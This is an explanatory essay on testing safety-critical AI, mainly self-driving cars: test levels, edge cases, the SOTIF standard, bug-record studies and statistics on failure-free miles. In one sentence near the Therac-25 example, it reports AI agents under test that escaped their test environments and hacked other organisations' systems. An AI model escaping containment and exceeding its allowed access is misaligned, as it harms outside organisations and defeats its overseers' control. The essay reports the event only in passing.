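# Software testing and real-world testing of safety-critical AI: what tests miss and how the gap is reduced

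## Software tests, road tests and what a failed test costs

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. For most software, a failed test is routine. A tester files a report, a programmer fixes the fault, and nobody outside the office hears of it. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft control system, a medical device or a self-driving car. Makers of self-driving cars run many of the same tests as any software company, but they can learn some of what they need to know only in traffic, among people who have no part in the test.

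An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving, within set limits, while it is engaged. Those limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the places, roads, speeds and weather for which the makers intend the system. A driverless taxi service's ODD might cover the streets of one city, by day and by night, but not in snow. The definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) includes conditions of the system itself, such as the vehicle's speed and the capability of its sensors.

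### The ordinary test loop

Testers check ordinary software against its specification, a written statement of what the program should do. For example, the specification for an online bank account application form might require applicants to be at least eighteen on the day they apply. A programmer implements this rule as a short function that takes a date of birth and returns yes or no.

Testers start with small pieces of software and work up to the whole. *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, the IEEE Computer Society's outline of its guide to software engineering, lists four levels of testing. A unit test runs the age function alone. An integration test runs it with the code it connects to, and may show that the form sends the month before the day while the function expects the day first. A system test runs the complete site in a browser, as an applicant would. In an acceptance test, the bank checks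 that it got what it ordered. At every level the tester needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether a result is right. Here the specification supplies that rule. In 2026 the function should return yes for an applicant born in May 2000 and no for one born in May 2015.

Suppose the unit tests pass because their author thought only of ordinary birthdays. During the system test, someone enters 29 February 2008 as the date of birth and 1 March 2026 as the day of application. The answer should be yes, but the function adds eighteen to the year and gets 29 February 2026. That date does not exist, so the program stops with an error.

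The tester files an incident report. Under the guidance in *SWEBOK v4*, the report should record when the test took place, who ran it and on which configuration of the software, and the test should be clear enough for another person to replicate. The programmer enters the same two dates, gets the same error and repairs the faulty line. She also notices that the specification leaves open whether this applicant is already eighteen on 28 February 2026, a question on which legal systems differ. The bank's lawyer picks an answer, someone adds it to the specification, and the oracle now covers leap days.

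The team then runs regression tests, which it repeats after a change to check that the repair works and that nothing else broke. It adds the leap-day case to these tests, so the case will run automatically from now on. The company then releases the new version to perhaps one user in a hundred and watches the error log. If something looks wrong, it rolls back to the old version, often within minutes. If a fault still gets through, a few applicants see an error message and have to try again.

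None of this testing proves that the web form is free of faults. *Chapter 4* of the older SWEBOK edition defines testing as checking a finite set of cases from a domain that is usually infinite. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. The team has to stop at some point, and *SWEBOK v4* describes this decision as weighing the costs and risks of the remaining failures against the cost of more testing. For a web form, the team can stop early because the remaining failures have minor consequences.

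The team's chance of finding a given fault depends on how it picks test cases. One approach is to follow the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation arises in use. About one person in 1,461 has a birthday on 29 February, so a tester who draws a thousand applicants at random has roughly an even chance of drawing none of them. Such a sample gives a fair estimate of how often users will encounter failures, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. Testers are more likely to find those by deliberately picking awkward cases, provided they can think of them.

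### A failed test on the road

A driving system repeats a series of steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the car's surroundings. Perception software turns their signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, planning selects a path and a speed for the car, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

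Suppose a company is testing a new version on a public street in the rain, with a trained safety driver at the wheel. A woman in a yellow raincoat is waiting at the kerb. The perception software learned from images taken mostly on dry days, with hardly anyone in yellow, and it labels her as a road sign. This example is partly based on an early perception system that Koopman describes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. The system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had left out rain and construction zones.

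The rest of the system then works correctly. Road signs don't move, so the prediction component forecasts no movement for this one. The planning component leaves the speed at 40 kilometres an hour, and the control component holds it there precisely. When the woman steps off the kerb, the car is covering eleven metres every second, and whether it brakes in time depends on the safety driver.

If the car struck the woman, the company can roll back the software that same afternoon, but that does not help her. The first users of the web form had come to the bank for an account, whereas she was only crossing a street and was not using the product. Releasing the new version to a handful of cars reduces the number of people who encounter it, but does not make a collision any less severe.

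The engineers also cannot repeat the test exactly. The bank's programmer typed in the same dates and got the same error, but on the street the light, the wet surface, the woman's stride and the car's position will all be different next time. Koopman and Wagner (2016) list this among the main difficulties in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, an early overview of the whole problem. Their example is a planner that generates candidate paths at random and keeps the best. Engineers who test the planner alone may be able to fix the random numbers and get the same path twice. With a complete vehicle, Koopman and Wagner warn, reproducing a run can be essentially impossible, and it takes real effort to make a robot show a given behaviour at all.

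Even the record of what happened is incomplete. ISO points out that a complete and true description of a traffic scene is available only in simulation; on the road, engineers have only what the sensors recorded, errors included. Burton adds, in the University of York post, that engineers may be unable to establish what state the system was in when it failed. These gaps weaken the regression test. If the repaired car stops for the next person in a yellow coat, the reason may be the repair or just better light.

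A test also needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the car passed. Hitting the woman is clearly a failure, but less serious cases are open to argument. For example, a car that brakes hard for everyone standing at the kerb is a nuisance and may get hit from behind, but if it never slows for them, it has no safety margin. Nobody has written down the right response for every combination of street, weather and posture, and Burton lists this lack of a detailed specification as an obstacle to defining pass and fail. The car has still failed if the woman jumps back unhurt, so the rule can't just be that nobody was injured. Koopman insists that a potentially severe event remains a safety issue even when luck prevents the harm.

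ISO defines a risk as unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", and its definitions allow a maker to express the acceptable level as a number, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres. Testers can use that number to judge whether a fleet is safe enough over a long period, but not whether a car should have slowed for a particular person on a particular street.

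### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Koopman and Wagner based their argument on the V model, a standard development process in the car industry. Engineers work down one arm of the V from requirements through design to code, then up the other arm through the tests. Each test checks the work against the document at the same height on the first arm. A unit test checks one module against its specification, and an acceptance test checks the whole system against its requirements. The bank's form went through a small version of this process.

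Machine learning breaks the connection between the two arms of the V model. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit a set of example images, so no programmer writes rules for recognising a pedestrian. The finished system has no line of code about raincoats, for example, that anyone could check against a requirement. Koopman and Wagner concluded that the training data are the de facto requirements, and asked how anyone would know that those requirements were complete. People cannot reliably guess where the gaps are, because a learned system can respond quite differently to two scenes that look almost the same to a person.

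The car also needs a different kind of repair. The programmer of the web form corrected one line and the lawyer settled one sentence, but the car's engineers have to add pictures of people in yellow coats, retrain the system, and then test whether its behaviour has changed and what else has changed. Koopman's later essay is more pessimistic about this than the 2016 paper, and says that the retraining may not work. He suspects, though he says he is speculating, that the problem lies with newer "end-to-end" systems, in which one training process covers the path from sensor data to driving behaviour and engineers have no obvious place to correct a fault.

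Two more difficulties in the 2016 paper come from the lack of a driver. The car industry's usual method grades a hazard as less serious if the driver can regain control, but a car with nobody at the wheel may not qualify for that lower grade. A car at speed also has to keep steering after something breaks until it reaches a safe place to stop, whereas a web server can shut down. Koopman and Wagner did not expect engineers to certify the learned parts by testing alone. They proposed a staged release that would start in easy conditions and expand by type of road and weather instead of by number of users. They also wanted a simpler, conventional program to run alongside the learned one and stop the car if the learned program's output became unsafe.

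The contrast with ordinary software is one of degree. Conventional software has killed people. Between 1985 and 1987, faults in the control program of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in at least six patients, several of whom died. Tests of software that never leaves a data centre can also harm outsiders. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. And a good part of any self-driving car is ordinary code, with ordinary bugs similar to the leap-day bug. Koopman and Wagner describe a project in which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre deliberately fed invalid values into autonomous vehicle software and found mishandled decimal numbers, memory overflows and failures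 when the clock jumped or ran backwards.

### Edge cases and unanticipated circumstances

Engineers usually use "edge case" to mean an extreme or unusual situation. Koopman argues that for a learned system, the term should depend on how well the training data represent the situation. In this sense, an edge case is a situation that is missing from or rare in the data and tests used to build a system, even if it is common in the world. Heavy winter coats are an edge case for a system whose makers collected all their data in summer. A damp road with no puddles is also an edge case if the data contain only dry roads and wet ones.

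The hardest examples contain only ordinary things. Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and signs, but the correct behaviour depends on how they are combined, and there are far more combinations of ordinary things than anyone can collect.

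Koopman extends the definition so that any mistake by an automated vehicle shows it had met an edge case, unless equipment was defective. He expects objections, and a fair one is that the term can then be applied to every failure after the event but can't be used to predict any. An advantage is that a company can no longer dismiss an incident as "just an edge case", because the phrase means only that the company's own data fell short.

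An unanticipated circumstance is a situation, or a combination of ordinary things, that the designers and testers did not foresee. It differs from an edge case, which is defined by what the data contain rather than by what people foresaw. Engineers who train a system in a desert city know that it can rain there. The first downpour is an edge case for the system, but because the engineers expect rain, they can keep the cars parked until they have data on it. They can't take such a specific precaution against a circumstance that nobody foresaw.

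### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor, a short circuit or a programming error. The car that mistook a woman for a road sign had none of these. ISO wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise even when everything works as built. It calls its goal the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. These hazards are caused by a functional insufficiency, which may be a limit of performance or a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included. The insufficiency can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

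The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it can lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the numbering of the areas. The examples here continue the pedestrian case.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person in a dark coat crosses by daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, as the engineers have found out |
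| **Unknown** | Area 4: a person crosses on stilts; nobody thought of it, but the car would stop | Area 3: a person in a yellow raincoat, before anyone has noticed the problem |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. For Area 2, as with the web form, engineers can write a test, improve the sensor or the software, and run the test again. They can also shrink the ODD so that the car does not drive into low sun. For Area 3, someone first has to discover the scenario. Analysis, simulation or a test track may reveal it without harming anyone, but it may also be discovered through a collision.

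No one can list what is left in Area 3, so developers have to estimate its risk as a whole. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the standard as requiring evidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria the developers have set. The four areas don't help with that estimate, because a team that has searched for years and a team that has hardly looked may both report no known open hazards, and their diagrams will look alike. ISO's 2022 edition also added a clause on the operation phase, under which makers keep monitoring for unknown hazards after the system is in use.

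## What bug records and test engineers report

The leap-day error was easy to find and repair, and the misread raincoat was neither. Researchers can partly measure which kind of fault is more common in real robots and driving systems. Open-source projects keep a public history of every change to their code, and several teams have read and sorted the repairs. Others have asked test engineers how they work and what they miss.

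### Repairs to two open driving systems

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined two driving systems: Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, which belongs to a foundation whose members include Intel and Hitachi. Both are meant to drive within set limits without a person ready to take over. The team searched the projects' records up to July 2019 for accepted code changes with words such as "fix", "bug" and "fault" in their titles or tags, and found 766. Two researchers separately labelled each change by root cause, symptom and affected component, then met to settle their differences. They counted 499 bugs, but some were counted more than once. Without duplicates, Autoware's count falls from 256 to 211.

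Many of the bugs are of kinds that also occur in ordinary software, such as a bank's. Wrong configuration, mostly in the settings for building and installing the software, caused 27 per cent of the bugs, almost as many as wrongly implemented algorithms (28 per cent). In 81 cases the software would not build or install, so it could not have run in a car, and in another 49 the symptom was a mistake in the documentation.

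The driving itself went wrong in 140 cases, or 28 per cent. The car held the wrong speed, planned a bad path, drifted in its lane or stopped in the wrong place. Ninety of these bugs affected the planning component. Researchers had concentrated on object detection, and Garcia and colleagues advised them to pay more attention to planning.

That advice relies on a count of repairs, which doesn't show how often each bug causes a failure on the road; that may range from every trip to once a year. The method was also very unlikely to pick up a failure like the one with the raincoat. None of the 13 root causes is a gap in the training data; the category called "data" covers badly defined data structures in the code. Of the 55 bugs in object detection, 28 crashed a program or stopped it from building, and only eight showed up in how the car drove. If engineers had retrained a network because it missed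 people in the rain, they might have logged the result as a new model instead of a fix, and the keyword search would have missed it.

The labels are also of little use for judging danger. Garcia and colleagues marked only five bugs as safety or security matters because they required an explicit statement in the bug report, but they thought that many of the 140 driving bugs were probably safety-critical. For the 53 bugs that crashed a program, it was rarely clear from the reports whether the car would have stalled or kept accelerating.

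A later study of the same two projects, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), covers 1,331 fixes. Path planning and configuration were again among the dominant patterns, and some kinds of bug recurred.

OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for ordinary cars, uses a neural network for much more of the driving than Apollo and Autoware, which divide the work among separate components. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study in which Tang and colleagues sorted 235 OpenPilot bugs. The largest group, 31 per cent, concerned the interface with particular car models, which the system still needs to send commands to the brakes and other controls. Another 26 per cent concerned planning and control, and bugs in the network formed a separate, smaller category.

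### The case for cheap tests

ArduPilot is open-source autopilot software that runs on more than a million vehicles, from drones and model planes to small submarines. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, expected most of its bugs to be hard to reproduce without a real aircraft. They filtered 29,081 code changes down to 333. Two of the researchers read each of these, an arbiter settled disagreements, and the team kept 228 as bug fixes. They then examined what it would take to trigger each bug.

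Only ten of the 228 bugs needed physical hardware. Thirteen needed several events to happen at once, and 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind or a person to throw the plane. That leaves at least 183 bugs, or 80 per cent, that a fairly plain simulation on an office computer should be able to trigger. Most of the bugs were also small, and the median repair touched one file. In one case, a single missing statement meant that a drone with its motors locked would respond to the parachute command by unlocking itself and spinning a motor. Two commands in a simulator are enough to expose this bug.

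Timperley and colleagues conclude that developers can find most robot bugs early and cheaply, before any flight. They cite Grottke and colleagues, who examined 520 faults in the onboard software of 14 NASA missions and found that 61 per cent had simple triggers. They also cite Cotroneo and colleagues, who studied software outside robotics and found no link between how complicated a bug's trigger was and how severe the developers rated it. If bugs with simple triggers do as much damage as those with complicated ones, a company takes a needless risk by leaving them for its field tests. Timperley and colleagues give the example of the ExoMars lander, which crashed in 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. Investigators later recreated the circumstances in simulation, and the simulated lander also crashed.

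But the investigators already knew what to recreate, and reproducing a known bug is much easier than finding an unknown one. Anyone could reproduce the leap-day error once somebody had typed in the right two dates. Of the ArduPilot bugs, 81 appear only when the software is configured in a particular way, which a tester would have to find. The team also judged the 80 per cent mostly from reading. They ran the faulty software for some bugs, but the paper demonstrates only three that their own test program triggered and detected.

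Timperley and colleagues concede that simple bugs may dominate their sample because they are easier for users to report and for developers to fix. They also warn that bugs may be harder to replicate in systems more complex than ArduPilot, which is built around a fairly simple control loop and does not have to tell pedestrians from road signs.

### The bugs that are left over

Another reply is that the harm may be concentrated in the minority of bugs that simple tests miss. *Avis* (2021), a paper on a tool for checking drone software, reports that sensor-handling bugs made up 20 per cent of the bug reports for ArduPilot and a second autopilot, PX4, but 40 per cent of the reported bugs that crashed the aircraft. A sensor bug was therefore more than two and a half times as likely as other reported bugs to have caused a crash. Most of the remaining bugs were errors of program logic, and nine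 in ten of those had no symptoms. Timperley and colleagues counted unreliable sensors as part of the surroundings, in the group with only 22 bugs. The two classifications don't match exactly, but they suggest that a small group of bugs can account for much of the danger, at least in drones.

Bug records can also understate that danger. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* used simulation to examine the symptoms of sensor bugs in the same two autopilots, and found that the projects' own records under-reported their frequency and impact. A simulator could evidently expose these bugs. According to *Avis*, the developers had unit tests for sensor failures but did not check those failures thoroughly across different environments. In conventional code, then, some of the dangerous bugs that remain could be found with low-effort tests that nobody ran.

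That answer does not apply as easily to learned perception, where bug records have a more basic limit because they include only failures that someone noticed and could describe. If a car regularly passes cyclists too closely but never touches one, the problem may never be recorded.

Open-source projects also differ from commercial fleets, whose faults become public mainly through crash reports and recalls. A robotaxi company with a large test department may have fixed most of its easy bugs, which would leave a higher share of hard ones. Cotroneo and colleagues found some evidence against this, since the share of simple bugs stayed constant over time in the projects they studied. It is not known whether the share also stays constant under the much heavier testing of a driverless fleet.

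### How engineers test, and why they avoid simulators

Many robot makers test on the real machine even though they know the case for simulation. *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with ten practitioners, few of whom used simulation for testing. The technical head of one start-up called it the best way to test certain modules, "but we don't. We test in the real-world." Field tests were common. One team ran them once or twice a week, and two others spent a week or two in the field after each development cycle. Five interviewees kept detailed logs, and some played the recorded data back to a robot to find out why it had made a choice.

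A survey by some of the same researchers seems to contradict this. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) reports complete answers from 82 robot developers, about 85 per cent of whom had used a simulator for testing. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers defined testing. *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation*, the survey's published version, explains that they counted manual trials during early design as testing, which they had not done in the interviews. The survey was also about simulators, and everyone who completed it had used one.

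Even in this group, 28 people had decided against using simulation for a project. Fifteen of them cited a lack of realism. One respondent had built a model without tyres, so the simulated vehicle cornered wrongly at speed. The same number cited a lack of time or resources, since building a virtual world takes a lot of work. Some simulators also give different results from the same starting conditions, which makes it hard to tell whether a bug fix has worked.

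For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2021) interviewed developers of driving systems at ten companies and then sent out 1,978 questionnaires, of which 100 came back complete. All ten interviewees had tested real vehicles, and five had tested in simulation. Among survey respondents, 57 per cent had tested real vehicles and 87 per cent had tested in simulation. More than half of the respondents worked at research institutes, which may not have a vehicle to test, so the interviews may better reflect industrial practice.

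About half of the respondents ran unit tests. To unit test a learned model, engineers cut a short stretch out of a recorded drive, label the objects in it by hand and compare the model's output with the labels. Scenario tests take even more work. Two interviewees said that setting up scenarios on a closed track often took two weeks to a month, and Lou and colleagues counted 258 lines of code for a simulated scene in which one car cuts into a lane.

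Road tests still revealed problems that nobody had expected during the scenario tests. On California highways, for example, one company discovered that its system had difficulty distinguishing the lane lines at sunset. As far as Lou and colleagues could tell, companies looked for such cases by driving more, but few could drive far. Only 8 per cent of respondents reported more than 100,000 kilometres of road testing.

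End-to-end driving had a poor reputation in industry at the time. None of the ten interviewees worked on it, and they said such models could not handle complicated traffic. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Learned systems came up throughout the interviews. The sample is small, and the team recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts. Nearly all of the practitioners now test in several environments, from pure simulation, to real hardware with simulated inputs, to complete vehicles.

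Test engineers consider simulation adequate for testing much of planning and control but doubt it for perception, because shadows, reflections and the quirks of real sensors are hard to imitate. Experiments give this view some support. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) ran the same tests on a small physical car and its simulated twin, and found that corrupted camera images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car.

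Ordinary testing methods still work for some failures of learned systems. One engineer told Song and colleagues that a model may behave differently after developers have converted and compressed it for the car's smaller computer. A team can check for this by running the same inputs through both versions. A tester at a vehicle manufacturer described critical failures that are harder to deal with because they occur only occasionally and are difficult to reproduce under identical conditions. None of the nine practitioners knew a general remedy for failures they could not reproduce, and even a complete log can be hard to get when the car is in another country.

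The interviewees also had no settled rule for when to stop testing. Two said they rely partly on experience when the measurements leave it unclear whether they have tested enough. Short schedules can push a team into accepting known limitations. One company sets mileage targets for each stage of a release. An analyst at another company said it was difficult to determine how much road driving would show that a system is mature.

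## How much failure-free driving a safety claim needs

Under simple assumptions, it is possible to calculate exactly how much road driving is needed to show that a system is mature. The answer depends on the failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per mile or per hour of operation. The rarer the failure, the further a car has to drive before a failure-free record is good evidence of safety. Road deaths are so rare that the distance needed is hundreds of millions of miles.

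### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − p. Its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). The engineers want to drive so far that a car with failure rate p would probably have failed by then. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of being fooled, they set e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

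n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n comes to about 275 million miles. If a test fleet covers that distance without a death, its makers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

A 95 per cent confidence level means that cars no safer than human drivers would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a car that has passed is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test, so it may not be 95 per cent.

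Cars safer than the average driver can also fail the test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would fail 19 times out of 20, one twice as safe would fail 78 per cent of the time, and one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. If one person dies during the test, the makers can continue, but they need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

### The RAND study

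Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

The study also estimated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20 per cent, and to show that the fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so claims about them need fewer miles of driving.

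| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 per cent better than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

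An improvement of 20 per cent takes a long time to show because the expected numbers of deaths are close together. Over 5 billion miles, the human rate implies about 54 deaths, and a rate 20 per cent lower implies about 43. Chance alone typically moves the lower number by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of eleven is just wide enough for 95 per cent confidence. Kalra and Paddock therefore arrive at roughly 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the fleet of 100 cars. Even over that distance, a test of a car that really is 20 per cent safer has only an even chance of showing the improvement. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes the 11 billion miles in the table, or 215 billion miles for an improvement of 5 per cent.

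These figures treat the human fatality rate as a known constant, but it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock point out that accounting for this uncertainty would require even more driving. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other kinds of evidence.

A larger fleet would cover the same number of miles in less time. At the same pace, 100,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under five days and 11 billion in about six months. But the company would already have put 100,000 cars on public roads, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes how early release might make the cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but also how the public reaction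 to a crash by an unready car might stop the industry.

One participant in an engineers' mailing list complained that Kalra and Paddock seemed to have picked the numbers in their study to fit a conclusion. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is how far the car has driven without an accident. He also defended the study's simple assumptions, arguing that if a company's mileage is too small to support its claim even assuming the car and the roads never change, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

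### The same limit in aircraft software

Aviation engineers had met the problem much earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a typical requirement that a flight-critical system have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one system on test, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with ten thousand. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten systems, and that one failure is too few for a good estimate.

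The requirement for cars is looser. At 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, about 2,700 times the rate in the aviation example.

Engineers usually fix each bug as they find it, and a reliability growth model extrapolates the improvement so that nobody has to test the final version from scratch. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.0008 over six recorded stages of repair. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, with each bug about four times as rare as the one before. If the line continues, the program meets the aviation requirement once engineers have removed 23 bugs.

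But a bug that is four times as rare takes four times as long to appear. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the straight line continues where there is no data.

Faster-than-real-time testing helps when a system rarely has to act and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli assumed a tenth of a second per test and varied how often the system receives an input in service. At ten inputs a second, the expected test time stays at 1.14 million years. At one input an hour it is 32 years, at one a day it is 16 months, and at one a month it is 16 days. A shutdown system that waits for a rare emergency might therefore be testable. Flight control systems and self-driving cars handle ten or more inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip.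 The tester also has to decide whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could measure the individual rates and multiply them. However, programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, they found that two or more versions failed together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that a team could test for 100 years without seeing a joint failure and still be wrong about the joint failure rate by a factor of a thousand.

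Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* how much a period of safe operation should add to prior confidence in a system. Strigini recalls that for airliners the answer was almost nothing. Suppose a new aircraft flies 5,000 hours before certification without an accident. The chance of this result is 99.9995 per cent if its true rate is one accident per billion hours, and still 99.95 per cent if the rate is a hundred times worse, so the flights barely help to tell the two cases apart. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the other evidence for claims of ultrahigh dependability was too weak to make them plausible.

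### Rare hazards and the heavy tail

Developers use test driving to measure a failure rate, but they also hope to lower that rate by fixing the problems the driving reveals. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued that the success of this approach depends on whether the danger comes from a few common hazards or from very many rare ones.

This example is a scaled-down version of his. In both worlds, a car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 10,000 miles on average. The engineers fix each type of hazard the first time a car meets it, and the fix always works.

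| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazard types | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with any one type | 100,000 miles | 100 million miles |
| Average distance between hazards at the start | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Share of the hazard left after a million test miles | about 0.005 per cent | about 99 per cent |

A hazard type remains until the fleet meets it. In the first world, the fleet can expect to meet each type ten times in a million miles, so the chance of missing a given type is e^(−10), or about 0.005 per cent. In the second world, it can expect only 0.01 encounters with each type over the same distance, so the chance of missing it is e^(−0.01), or about 99 per cent. After those million miles, the engineers in the second world have fixed about a hundred problems, but their car still meets a new one roughly every 10,100 miles.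 They would need a billion test miles to reduce the hazard to 0.005 per cent of its original level.

Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of event are each rare but together common. Koopman's own example used larger figures, with a surprise every million miles and a billion miles of testing. In his heavy-tailed case, all the repairs increased the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

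A test team can track how often new kinds of surprise appear to get some idea of whether more driving and fixing will make the car much safer. If new kinds become steadily less frequent, the team is running out of common hazards to find. If they keep appearing at the same rate and each one is different, more driving and fixing will not help much. This method only works for surprises that occur often enough to count, and the kinds that kill people may be too rare to show any trend.

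Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, and nobody has measured the whole tail. Real traffic presumably contains both kinds of hazard. In a more recent essay on edge cases, he writes that companies have concluded, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. That is his interpretation, and he is a critic of the industry.

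The example is too pessimistic in assuming that a repair helps only with the hazard that prompted it. If engineers retrain a car to recognise people in yellow raincoats, it may also get better at recognising road workers in yellow vests. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short note, acknowledges that generalising from observed surprises to whole classes of them will help. But the example also assumes that every repair works and breaks nothing else, which is too optimistic given Koopman's doubts about retraining.

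### Independent miles, unchanged software, unchanged roads

The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because its derivation assumes that the miles are independent and that neither the car nor its surroundings change during the test.

Failures are not independent if they come in bursts. A sudden change in driving conditions might cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and a defect in one car is present in every other car with the same software. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call the assumption of random, independent software failures clearly questionable because of such shared defects. If fatal failures come in groups of three on average, a fleet with the same overall failure rate has only a third as many separate failure events, so it would need about 825 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million.

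Software changes much faster than a fleet can collect that many miles. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, suggests that every update, perhaps every week, may invalidate the driving experience gathered before it. RAND's hypothetical fleet covers 420,000 miles in a week. If engineers counted only the miles since the last update, a week without a death would rule out only fatality rates above about 700 per 100 million miles, about 650 times the human rate.

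Discarding all earlier miles is too strict when an update changes only a small part of the system. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest a possible defence of assuming a constant failure rate across versions. A separate safety subsystem, such as a conventional program that can stop the car, might keep the overall rate roughly the same while the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation, because new learned software also makes new kinds of mistakes for the subsystem to catch. They reject assuming that the latest version continues an improving trend in failures or disengagements. Any update can make a car worse, and the trend won't show it until the next failure.

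Driving conditions may also differ between testing and service, for example if a company tests in summer and operates in winter, or moves to a city with more roadworks and thunderstorms. Zero deaths on quiet suburban streets doesn't show that a car is safe elsewhere, so the test miles need to match the operational profile of the planned service. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a human baseline that makes their cars look safer, for example by comparing their own driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

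### Adding evidence from before the road test

The zero-failure formula uses only a car's mileage and leaves out everything else engineers know about it. Strigini finds this unrealistic, since any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in a vehicle before it reaches the road. He and his colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference. They estimate how probable each failure rate is before the test, which is called the prior, and then update that estimate with the driving record.

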